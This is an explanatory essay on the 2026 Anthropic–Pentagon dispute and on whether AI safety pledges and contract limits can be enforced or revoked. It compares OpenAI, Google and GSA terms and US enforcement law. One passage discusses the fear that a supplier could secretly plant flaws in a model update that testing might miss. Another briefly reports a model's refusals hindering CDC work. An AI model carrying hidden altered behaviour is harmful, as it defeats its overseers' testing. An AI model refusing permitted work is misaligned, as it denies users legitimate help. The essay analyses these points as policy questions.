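# Whether AI safety commitments made under government pressure can bind or be undone

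## The 2026 dispute and the two kinds of pressure

A safety commitment is a promise a company makes about how it will build, test, release or permit the use of its AI. It may appear in a contract, a published policy or a public pledge. Government officials may want a company to drop a limit that blocks a military or police use, or to promise more testing and caution than it would choose for itself. Because governments are large customers with legal powers that no other customer has, they can back either request with a threat to the company's business.

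When a state threatens an AI company, the company either promises what the state asked for or refuses. The difficulty usually comes later, when the officials have changed, the threat has lapsed, or a judge has struck it down. Someone then has to decide whether the company can take back a promise it made and whether anyone can hold the company to it.

The main example is the 2026 dispute between Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the US Department of Defense, or Pentagon. The Trump administration and the court papers call the Pentagon the Department of War.

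### The dispute to 3 March 2026

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since November 2024, at first through a partnership with the software company Palantir. In March 2025 the Pentagon adopted Claude Gov, a line of models for national security customers, and in July 2025 it awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon's counterintelligence agency gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out this history in August in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and the two sides agree on nearly all of it.

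Anthropic supplied these models with usage restrictions. The restrictions for the Pentagon were looser than those for commercial customers and allowed, for instance, offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. They never allowed mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets with no human in the loop. Both limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see what military users typed into the models and had no technical means of stopping them.

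In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the platform through which the Pentagon offers commercial models to its three million staff. Pentagon officials asked for a term allowing "all lawful uses", with no further limits set by the company. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was still exchanging drafts with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy on 9 January 2026. Hegseth signed a memorandum, which the Department of War (2026) issued as its AI strategy, telling officials to write "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days. He also wrote that the department must use models free of usage policies "that may limit lawful military applications". On paper this left Michael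 little room to grant an exception, though he kept negotiating.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns "understandable", and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the term. He made two threats. The Pentagon might designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, anyone affiliated with it, and every other agency. This designation is a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security systems, and it lets the Pentagon exclude the supplier and its products. Or the Pentagon might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry to serve national defence, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

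Anthropic refused on 26 February. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree, and offered to help move the military to another supplier if the Pentagon preferred one. He also called the two threats contradictory, since one treated the company as a security risk and the other its product as essential to security. The threats do conflict, although an official who needs a product and distrusts its maker might well make both.

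At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline had run out, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others that depended on it. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could do any commercial business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March, in two letters that relied on different statutes. Anthropic received them on 4 March. That morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that he thought the two sides were "very close here".

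### A limit or a veto

Hegseth rejected the two restrictions mainly because he thought no supplier should hold a veto over lawful military operations. He told Amodei on 24 February that other vendors had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over the department. Michael's reasons were more practical. On surveillance, he argued that the country already has "a robust set of laws", DefenseScoop reported in February. On weapons, he was planning for swarms of armed drones and underwater vehicles some years ahead, which a rival such as China could also build. He said on a podcast that he needed "a reliable, steady partner" for that work, according to SecurityWeek.

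The best evidence for the word "veto" is Michael's account of a meeting on 4 December 2025. He said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the restrictions. If that is right, a commander would have depended on a supplier answering the phone during an operation. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, argues more generally that a vendor that reserves control over lawful uses of a critical product leaves the military uncertain whether it can rely on that product.

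Anthropic denied that it wanted any such role. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the two exceptions concerned broad areas of use and that operational decisions belong to the military. The California district court found no evidence that the company had sought any say in operations beyond the usage policies. A supplier with no technical control over a deployed model also has little power to veto anything, because it can only object that the customer broke the contract. According to Fortune (2026), Michael also worried about later models, fearing that a rogue developer could "poison the model" and make it useless to the military. The supplier's lack of control is a weaker answer to that worry, because a company does control how it trains the next version.

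A disagreement about the law underlay the argument about vetoes. Amodei objected to autonomous weapons because present models are too unreliable to choose targets alone, a problem that better models might one day fix. His objection to surveillance concerned the law. Agencies can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, he wrote, and AI can assemble those scattered records into a picture of any person's life. An "all lawful uses" term protects people only as far as the law does, and Anthropic thought the law had fallen behind in this area. Hegseth answered that the president and the American people, not technology executives, decide such things. Someone could share Amodei's view of surveillance law and still think that Congress, rather than a company, should fix it, so the strength of the Pentagon's position does not depend on existing law being adequate.

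### Pressure to give up a commitment and pressure to make one

The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to give something up. Governments also ask companies for new commitments, as the White House did with the voluntary accord that AI companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. Such a request carries some pressure even without a stated threat, because the office making it also influences contracts and regulation.

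Letting a company cancel a commitment made under government pressure could restore a restriction or remove a safeguard, depending on what the government demanded. If a company gives in and accepts an "all lawful uses" term, the government will want to hold it to that promise. The company may want its old restriction back once the pressure eases, and cancelling the agreement would restore it. If officials instead press a company to promise outside testing of its models before release, the company has a reason to skip the tests once those officials lose interest, and a right to cancel would remove that safeguard.

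No general rule about promises made under government pressure is therefore good or bad for safety. A rule that makes them easy to undo would help a company recover a limit on surveillance, but it would also help a company escape a duty to test. The direction of the pressure also affects who would notice a breach and object. The Pentagon has a strong reason to notice if a supplier blocks a use that its contract allows, whereas a promise to the public about testing may have no single beneficiary with the knowledge or the standing to complain.

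### Refusal, signature and a change of policy

A company under pressure can refuse, sign an agreement, or change its own policy without signing anything.

Anthropic refused. Its two restrictions stayed in place, and there was no new agreement for it to cancel afterwards. It could still challenge the government for carrying out the threat, and it filed two cases on 9 March. The results so far are opposite: the California court held one designation unlawful in August, but an appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. When Morse (2026) wrote about the case on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Anthropic's October request for a rehearing was still open.

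A company that signs an agreement under government pressure may be able to claim economic duress, a contract-law defence for a party that agreed because of a wrongful threat to its business and had no reasonable alternative. An agreement made under duress is voidable, which means that it is valid until the wronged party chooses to cancel it. If Amodei had signed on the afternoon of 27 February, the legal questions would be whether Hegseth's ultimatum was wrongful and whether Anthropic had a reasonable alternative. Because he did not sign, the doctrine does not apply to Anthropic. It matters mainly for companies that agree to the government's demands. OpenAI, Anthropic's rival, reached an agreement with the Pentagon in the same days, but Bloomberg's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) mentions no threat against OpenAI, and a company that signs willingly cannot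 claim duress.

A company can also rewrite its published policy on its own authority. Anthropic did this at about the time of the dispute, when it removed a commitment never to release catastrophically harmful AI, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69*. The center, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, criticizes the change and sees it as part of a wider weakening of such commitments. It says Anthropic justified the change by arguing that a company that kept stricter rules alone would fall behind its rivals and do little to reduce the overall risk. The case shows how easily a company can change a commitment when no other party has to agree. It is not an example of surrender to a government, since nothing in the center's account suggests that the Pentagon asked for the change. Duress law is also irrelevant here, because a company that regrets changing its own policy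 can reverse the change.

Unilateral changes are the hardest of the three to judge from outside. Lawsuits and contracts leave written records, although a contract may be secret. When a company quietly edits its policy, it is hard to tell whether it was responding to a private threat or keeping up with competitors.

One company can also do several of these things at once. Within a few months, Anthropic gave up most of its military restrictions in negotiation, refused to give up two, and withdrew a separate promise about releasing models. It makes more sense to judge each commitment separately than to classify a company as firm or yielding.

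### The ladder of threats

How much a company lost by promising or refusing depends on what the government threatened. The threats in this dispute and the ordinary tools of federal purchasing can be roughly ranked by severity.

In the mildest form of pressure, the government lets a contract lapse or stops using the product, and finds a supplier that accepts its terms. In March, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted in its *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* that everyone, including Anthropic, agreed the Pentagon could do this. Losing a $200 million agreement would have hurt Anthropic, but it had recently raised $30 billion from investors, so non-renewal alone gave the Pentagon limited leverage.

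Debarment, the ordinary procedure for barring a firm from federal contracts, goes further. The firm usually gets notice and a chance to respond before the bar takes effect. The government did not use this procedure against Anthropic, but Trump's order of 27 February had a similar reach, with no hearing beforehand. Judge Lin, who heard the California case, gave the example that the order would have stopped the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website.

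A supply-chain-risk designation is legally narrower but more damaging to a supplier's reputation. Section 3252, one of the two statutes Hegseth relied on, lets the secretary exclude a supplier from national security systems to guard against sabotage by an adversary. The secretary need not give the supplier a hearing first, but must consult procurement officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress. The section gives no power over other agencies' purchases or over contractors' business unrelated to such systems. Much of the harm comes from the label, which the government had never before put on an American company and which signals to every customer that the Pentagon regards the supplier as a possible saboteur.

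Hegseth's announcement of 27 February went beyond that statute, to contractors' other business. Read literally, it meant that a firm running its customer-service chatbot on Claude could not also supply the military. Bloomberg put Anthropic's business customers at more than 300,000, and the company told the court that the government's actions could jeopardise hundreds of millions of dollars in the near term. Government lawyers later retreated, telling the California district court that contractors would not lose military work for using Claude elsewhere. By then customers had had weeks to take the announcement literally, and a company facing an ultimatum has to reckon with the threat as officials state it, before lawyers narrow it.

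Compulsion is the strongest form of pressure, because an order under the Defense Production Act would remove the choice to refuse, whereas every weaker measure takes away customers. Hegseth raised this possibility on 24 February and then chose the designation. The government still applied some compulsion. Trump warned of "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic did not help during the phase-out, and Hegseth declared that the company would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. The military needed the time. Fortune reported in March that it was still using Claude to help identify targets in the war with Iran. In September the Pentagon was still finishing the move of its classified AI work to other suppliers, according to Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

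Each step is further from an ordinary decision about what to buy. The cost to the company does not rise as evenly, and a debarment can close off more government business than a designation. A government that declines to renew a contract acts as any dissatisfied customer might, and a company that gives in to avoid that has made a commercial choice. At the higher steps, officials need specific legal authority, and the company's later arguments depend on whether they had it.

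To judge any commitment that a company gave, changed or kept under such pressure, a reader has to answer these questions:

1. What did the company promise, to whom, and in what form?
2. Who can enforce the promise, and who can revoke it?
3. What did the government threaten, and did it have the legal power to carry out that threat?
4. If the company signed, did it have a reasonable alternative, and has it since lost the right to cancel by accepting the benefits or waiting too long?
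5. Does it pay the company to keep the promise, and will it still pay once the pressure has gone?
6. What happened to other companies that states pressed in a similar way?
7. Could different terms, or a different enforcer, make the promise last?

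## Reading what a military AI contract obliges each side to do

A contract for a military AI model is a licence with conditions. A reader needs to know whom it binds, which uses it forbids, who decides whether a use is lawful, who would see a breach, and what the wronged side can then do. Companies mostly talk publicly about the forbidden uses, but whether those limits have any effect depends largely on the other terms, many of which are secret. The full details of Google's 2026 contract are classified, according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal*, and OpenAI has published only a few clauses of its contract.

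### Anthropic's limits on paper

Anthropic put its two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in a usage policy, which lists what customers agree not to do with a model. The Pentagon used Claude Gov through Anthropic's partners' platforms, and those partners agreed to the policy, according to the August order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. If a military user had broken a restriction, Anthropic would probably have had to raise it first with a partner, which had its own Pentagon business to protect.

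The commercial version of Claude has two further layers of protection: Anthropic trains the model to behave in certain ways, and separate software monitors for harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. In Claude Gov, that software only recorded risk scores for prompts. It could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores. A deployed Claude model does not change on its own, and Anthropic cannot access it, alter it or shut it down. To change the model, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon then tests and approves.

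A model's training can limit a customer more directly than a policy does, because a refusal stops a use before it happens, whereas a contract gives the supplier grounds to complain afterwards. Refusals are also imprecise, and in 2025 they got in the way of the federal public health agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using Anthropic's commercial model instead of Claude Gov, and the model refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem.

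Anthropic could not see the prompts, so it could learn of a breach only by asking or being told. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive, talking to a software vendor, had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. The court record does not show what worried the executive, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use. Michael still listed the episode in his memorandum of 2 March as a reason for the supply-chain-risk designation.

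### The fear about the next model

In the same memorandum, Michael argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. He repeated the claim in a court declaration on 17 March but left it out of another a week later. By the summer, the government's lawyers had stopped defending the claim. They argued instead that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance" to suit its own moral and policy views.

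The fear that Anthropic could slip unwanted functions into an update is better founded, because the supplier trains each new version and the workings of a trained model are hard to inspect. Judge Lin answered that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new Claude model on prompts that resemble real tasks, and that the Pentagon decides when to deploy it. Many other defence suppliers could also try to misuse an update in this way. The government offered no evidence that its tests would miss a planted flaw, which was enough to decide the point in Anthropic's favour but does not prove that the tests would catch one. Someone could accept the ruling and still regard the risk as serious for every AI supplier. The appeals court in Washington has since upheld the other designation, so Lin's findings do not settle what the government may do about the risk.

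An "all lawful uses" term does not reduce this risk, because a company can grant the Pentagon every lawful use of its current model and still train the next one however it likes. Lin took the government's argument as a concession that accepting the term alone on 27 February would not have spared Anthropic the punishment.

Terms about testing and notice fit the problem better. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the whole federal government, proposed some in March in a draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The clause would have required suppliers to make a reasonable effort to let agencies try a major new version for 30 days before the old one was withdrawn. It would also have required them to report, within seven days, a change that materially weakened a model's guardrails or the truthfulness of its answers.

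### OpenAI's red lines and its clauses

OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published the next day, lists three red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. The post also quotes the relevant contract clauses, so outsiders can compare them with the red lines.

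The clauses are narrower than the red lines. They let the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes". The system may not "independently direct autonomous weapons", but only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If no such rule covers a particular weapon, the clause does not stop the system from directing it. The limit on high-stakes decisions has the same condition. On surveillance, the first version ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information "as consistent with these authorities", meaning a list of existing laws, orders and directives. Monitoring under even a loose constraint appears to fall outside that ban.

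OpenAI and the Pentagon amended their contract on 2 March, which OpenAI said was meant to make its principles as clear as possible. The amendment bars anyone from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. A second sentence extends the ban to tracking people with "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". This improves on the first version because it covers the purchased location and browsing records that Amodei had objected to. OpenAI also said the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement, but the published clauses do not contain that assurance.

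The amendment prohibits only intentional surveillance. According to the California district court, Anthropic told the Pentagon during the negotiations that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". The ban does not clearly cover that case. An analyst could ask a model to trace a foreign network, get back profiles of several thousand Americans, and truthfully say that he had not intended to collect them.

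### Software and staff as safeguards

OpenAI's argument relies less on these clauses than on how it delivers the model. The Pentagon can use the model only through the cloud, and OpenAI does not put it on edge devices, meaning hardware in the field such as a drone. OpenAI also runs what it calls a safety stack around the model, including classifiers, which are programs that flag forbidden requests. Engineers with security clearances help the government use the system, and cleared safety researchers stay involved. OpenAI argued that this arrangement lets it verify for itself that nobody crosses the red lines, and that its contract therefore has more guardrails than Anthropic's did. OpenAI can at least see more of how its model is used than Anthropic could, since Anthropic could not read even the risk scores.

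In a memorandum to staff dated 27 February, which the news site The Information published in early March, Amodei called the safety layer "safety theater" and described much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon had said as "just straight up lies", according to the California district court. In its post, OpenAI was replying to Anthropic's earlier public statement rather than to the memorandum, but it addressed the same doubts. It wrote that the Pentagon considers mass domestic surveillance illegal and had no plans for it, and argued that fully autonomous weapons would need a model running on the device, which a cloud-only contract does not permit.

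The argument about weapons holds for a drone that must work without a radio link. It is weaker for a model in a data centre that picks targets and passes them to a weapon over a network. Classifiers can flag a request to watch a named American, but a table of phone locations looks much the same whether an agency got it with a warrant or bought it from a broker. Still, "theater" is too strong a word for software that can block requests. Nobody outside the two organisations can measure how often it would block the disputed uses.

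The published clauses also do not settle what happens if a filter blocks a request that the Pentagon considers lawful. The contract lets the Pentagon use the AI system for all lawful purposes, but OpenAI says it has "full discretion" over the safety stack. That phrase does not appear in the clauses OpenAI published.

### A surveillance ban when the law changes

A limit that refers to the law can mean the law when the contract is signed or when the AI is used. OpenAI chose the first meaning. It wrote that the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so that later changes would not loosen the limits.

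The published text supports this reading in one place. A sentence about testing systems before deployment cites DoD Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, by its date, 25 January 2023. The ban on directing weapons depends on "law, regulation, or Department policy", with no date. The surveillance clauses name the National Security Act of 1947 and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, but those years are part of the statutes' names and do not fix a version. Without further qualification, "applicable law" would usually mean the law in force when somebody acts.

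The Pentagon could rewrite the directive without Congress, because the directive is its own policy, so that a certain class of weapon no longer needs human control. On OpenAI's reading, the ban would still apply wherever the 2023 rules required human control. If the directive in force on the day of use governs instead, the ban would shrink as soon as the new directive took effect, and the Pentagon would have loosened its own obligation without asking OpenAI.

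If Congress gave agencies wider powers to monitor Americans, a government lawyer could argue that the whole ban changes with the law, because the amendment of 2 March opens with the words "consistent with applicable laws". The best counterargument is the sentence about commercially acquired data. Buying such data is already legal, so the sentence would add almost nothing if the ban only followed the law. Courts generally try to give every sentence of a contract some effect, so the better reading is that the Pentagon gave up a practice the law allows. However, the sentence begins with what "the Department understands" the limit to mean, which is weaker than a plain promise.

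The hardest case is one where government lawyers adopt a looser interpretation of an old statute, perhaps in a secret opinion. Fixing the law at its 2026 wording does not prevent this, because the wording stays the same. The outcome depends on who decides what the statute means, and the clauses OpenAI published name no arbitrator or outside reviewer. In practice the Pentagon's lawyers would decide first, and OpenAI could object if it found out.

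Anthropic's restrictions avoided most of this because they named the forbidden activities directly and applied whether or not the law allowed those activities. A later statute could not have loosened the restrictions. The parties could still have argued about where ordinary data analysis ends and mass surveillance begins.

### Ending the contract after a breach

The remedy OpenAI mentions is ending the contract if the Pentagon breaks its terms. How effective that would be depends on where the model runs. A supplier that runs a model in a cloud it controls can cut off access. Anthropic delivered its models into the Pentagon's systems and could not turn them off, so ending the contract would have removed the military's right to use Claude but left it with a working model.

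The better remedy is also the one a military customer has most reason to fear. In his memorandum, Michael warned that Anthropic might interfere with a model during an operation, although Anthropic had no way to do so. OpenAI says it runs and updates software that stands between the Pentagon and the model, which would give it more power to interfere than Anthropic ever had. The Pentagon could reply that OpenAI has shown no sign of wanting to interfere, since it agreed to let its models be used for all lawful purposes. But that argument depends on trust in a particular company and has little to do with the technology.

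### What Google and xAI accepted

In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called "all lawful use" highly unusual language when the Pentagon demanded it of Anthropic. But by the end of April, Google had followed OpenAI and Elon Musk's company xAI in accepting use for "any lawful purpose" on classified networks, Fortune (2026) reported. The reporting includes little about xAI's terms beyond that phrase.

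More is known about Google's terms, mostly because The Information obtained details of them. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* (2026) reports that the deal amended a $200 million contract Google already had. The deal covers the same two subjects as Anthropic's restrictions. The system "is not intended" for, and "should not be used" for, mass surveillance inside the United States or autonomous weapons that lack "appropriate human oversight and control", as quoted in The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal*. The weapons limit expressly includes target selection, which OpenAI's published clauses do not mention.

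These words probably do not bind the Pentagon. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, told The Decoder that the phrasing has no legal force and that such a use would be unwelcome but not a breach. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal research institute at New York University, pointed out that "appropriate human oversight" does not necessarily require a person between the choice of a target and the order to fire. The Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* reports that another sentence denies Google "any right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". Under that wording, a company could still object to an unlawful operation if it knew of the operation and could show that it was unlawful.

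Google is unlikely to know, because it cannot see the military's queries or the answers on classified networks, which have no connection to the internet. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, whereas OpenAI kept control of its own. Google's agreement therefore appears weaker than OpenAI's in both its wording and its technical safeguards. More than 580 Google employees had anticipated this and urged the company to refuse all classified work, arguing that nothing less could guarantee that its models played no part in such uses. Google publicly defended the agreement by saying that it supports national security alongside other leading suppliers, in areas such as logistics, cybersecurity and the protection of infrastructure.

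In February, Google pulled out of a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice control for swarms of autonomous drones, The Next Web reported, citing Bloomberg. Google officially cited a lack of resources, but internal records pointed to an ethics review. A company can refuse to build a weapon system without anyone else's cooperation, and it doesn't need to see anyone's prompts to enforce that limit. However, the refusal does not stop the customer from using a general model for part of the same job.

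### The government-wide clause

The GSA's March draft would have extended the Pentagon's demand across the federal government. Suppliers would have granted an irrevocable licence, for the length of the contract, to use their systems for "any lawful Government purpose". The draft barred systems from refusing requests because of the supplier's "discretionary policies", but it did not require suppliers to retrain their models or alter the weights, the numbers that training produces. Suppliers would have had to remove filters that enforced company policy, but could apparently have kept refusals built in by training. The two sides could also have agreed to change the licence terms for a particular order, so a supplier with enough bargaining power could have kept a restriction.

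After objections from industry, the GSA dropped the "any lawful" licence in June. The revised licence covered only the purposes and scope of work in each contract, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The agency released the final text at the end of September, and it took effect on 19 October as a class deviation, a departure from the normal purchasing rules that serves as policy until the agency withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. Officials may also add it to existing contracts. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) goes through the main changes and does not mention a return of the "any lawful" licence, which suggests that the narrower version survived.

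The final clause still overrides a supplier's conflicting policies and terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). If the licence does cover only the work in the contract, a supplier's ban on surveillance would conflict with the clause only when an agency had ordered surveillance work. The government may also suspend use of a model at any time, Will reported, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the supplier had fixed a performance problem. The supplier must still report within seven days any material change that weakens the model's guardrails.

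The Pentagon's January policy, by contrast, still calls for "any lawful use" language in its own AI contracts. The Pentagon and the GSA have also treated Anthropic differently since the spring. The GSA suspended Claude on its shared AI platform on the day of Trump's order in February. On 27 October it announced a larger government-wide agreement with the company, with 40 per cent off usage charges and no minimum purchase, according to Wilkinson (2026), *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*.

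## Finding who can enforce or revoke a public pledge

If Google's filters blocked a use that its contract allows, the Pentagon would have a claim against Google. But companies make most safety commitments to the public rather than to a customer, in blog posts, published policies and documents signed at the White House, and usually nobody has a claim when a company breaks one.

### Why a pledge is usually not a contract

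American courts enforce a promise as a contract when each side gives something, called consideration, in exchange for what the other gives. Consideration need not be money, but the parties must have bargained for it. A company that announces it will test whether its models can help with biological weapons asks the public for nothing in return, so its announcement is a gratuitous promise, which courts generally don't enforce.

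A pledge signed with officials looks more like a bargain, because companies sometimes make promises to head off regulation. But an official at a signing ceremony cannot promise that Congress will not legislate, and only officials with contracting authority can bind the United States to a contract. Both sides also tend to call these pledges voluntary, which is good evidence that neither meant to create a legal duty.

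Outsiders could rarely enforce a pledge even if it were a contract. Someone who is not a party can enforce a contract only if the parties intended to give that person a benefit they could claim. Testing a developer's models makes everyone a little safer, but courts treat people who merely gain in this way as incidental beneficiaries, who cannot sue.

A company that regrets a pledge can delete it without proving duress, because duress is a ground for cancelling a binding agreement and the pledge is not one.

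However, withdrawing a pledge affects only the future. While a pledge is on a company's website, it is also a statement to customers and investors about how the company behaves. If that statement is false, other areas of law may apply.

### Laws that can give a pledge force

| Route | Who can bring the case | What they must prove | Usual sanction | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission Act, section 5 | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | A claim or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers on a point that matters to their choices | An order to stop, then fines of about $53,000 for each breach of the order | Federal law, so pre-emption is not an issue |
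| Securities fraud, Rule 10b-5 | The Securities and Exchange Commission, or investors who bought or sold | A materially false statement, made knowingly or recklessly; investors must also prove reliance and loss | Damages or civil penalties | Federal law, so pre-emption is not an issue |
| Promissory estoppel | A person who relied on the promise | A promise likely to make people act, actual reliance, and injustice if the court does nothing | Usually compensation for what the reliance cost | State case law, with no AI statute behind it |
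| California's SB 53 | The state attorney general | Failure to publish a safety framework or to follow it, or a false statement about following it | Up to $1 million per violation | Took effect on 1 January 2026; a target for federal pre-emption |
| New York's RAISE Act | The state attorney general | Much the same failures as in California | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027; a target for federal pre-emption |

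The FTC has long used section 5 against companies that broke their own privacy policies. Its 2012 settlement with Facebook over privacy promises carried no fine but put the company under a binding order. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of breaking that order. The FTC could enforce a safety pledge the same way. If a company told customers that an outside evaluator tests every model before release, and then released one untested, the FTC could call the claim deceptive. It would have to show that the testing mattered to people choosing a product, which is easier to show for data security than for a remote risk of catastrophe.

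A company can avoid most of this danger by announcing a policy change before acting on it, because deception law penalizes companies for acting differently from what they tell people.

The FTC must also be willing to bring a case. In December 2025 it set aside its own order against Rytr, an AI writing service, after the administration told it to review orders that might burden AI innovation. Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump made chairman of the FTC in 2025, is also a vice chair of the White House task force that agrees safety deadlines with AI companies, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. An official who helped arrange a pledge is well placed to notice a breach but may be reluctant to announce that the arrangement failed.

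State consumer law gives private citizens a more limited way to challenge a company's public statements. Marc Kasky, a California activist, sued Nike in 1998 over what it had said publicly about conditions in its suppliers' factories. The state's supreme court held in 2002 that such statements could count as commercial speech and so fall under false advertising law. Nike settled the next year for $1.5 million. Kasky was able to sue without having lost anything himself, but California voters changed the rule in 2004, and a private plaintiff must now have lost money or property.

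Investors can show a loss more easily, because a broken promise can lower a share price, but judges dismiss suits over vague ideals. Shareholders sued Hewlett-Packard after its chief executive resigned over breaches of the company's ethics code, and a federal appeals court ruled against them in 2017 because the code was aspirational. A company that writes "safety comes first" is probably protected from such suits for the same reason. It takes a greater risk if it writes that a named auditor has confirmed its controls work.

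This route will matter more as AI developers sell shares to the public. In a leaked prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Such a warning helps a company defend itself against investors who later say they weren't told of the danger, but it would not excuse a false description of the tests the company runs today. People who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company over a false prospectus without proving that it meant to mislead them. A successful claim would compensate them for their losses but would not make the company run the tests.

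Promissory estoppel, the one doctrine designed for promises made without an exchange, has a poor record against public assurances by large companies. In 1993 a Michigan trial judge ordered General Motors to keep building cars at its Willow Run plant, because the township of Ypsilanti had granted tax breaks after the company spoke of keeping jobs there. An appeals court reversed the order within months, treating the company's statements as the normal talk of a business seeking a tax break. A member of the public who felt safer because of an AI pledge would have an even weaker case than the township, which had at least given up revenue. The best claimant might be an employee. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on the control of superhuman AI. A researcher who turned down another job to join that team, and never got the computing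 power, could point to a specific promise and a loss from relying on it.

### State laws that make companies follow their own frameworks

SB 53 and the RAISE Act make public pledges easier to enforce than the older doctrines do. They apply to a frontier safety framework, a company's published policy on what risks its strongest models may pose and what it will do at each level of risk. California's SB 53 requires companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million to publish such a framework and comply with it. The company still chooses what to promise in the framework, and the state enforces those promises.

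The Midas Project, a watchdog group, made an early attempt to use the Californian law in February 2026. It alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards its framework required for a model with high cyber capabilities. OpenAI answered that the safeguards applied only when a model could also act on its own over long periods, and that the framework's wording on this was ambiguous. The dispute resembles one over a contract, but the Midas Project cannot take it to court because only the attorney general can sue.

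The statute also lets companies weaken their frameworks. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Once it has done so, the state can enforce only the new version.

The law would not have protected the two limits that Anthropic defended against the Pentagon either. SB 53 covers catastrophic risk, roughly the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage, and the definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government. Mass surveillance that federal law permits would fall outside the definition because it would not cause that kind of harm and would be lawful federal activity.

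New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it close to California's law. But New York requires developers to report a serious safety incident within 72 hours, while California normally allows 15 days.

Federal officials have threatened both statutes. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and told White House advisers to draft legislation that would override many of them. An executive order cannot itself repeal a state law, which takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. In the summer of 2025 the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. In late September 2026 the White House and the companies were still describing federal safety rules as something that might come later,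 which suggests that Congress had not by then replaced the state laws with a federal regime. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* argues for such a regime and counts White House voluntary commitments among its existing building blocks. A company's promise to follow a framework under SB 53 therefore depends on a law that Congress or the courts could still override.

### What happened to the 2023 commitments

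The promises that AI companies made to the Biden White House are the largest test so far of unenforced pledges. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. The eight commitments ranged from testing models for dangerous abilities to labelling AI-generated images. The White House set up no way to check whether the companies kept them.

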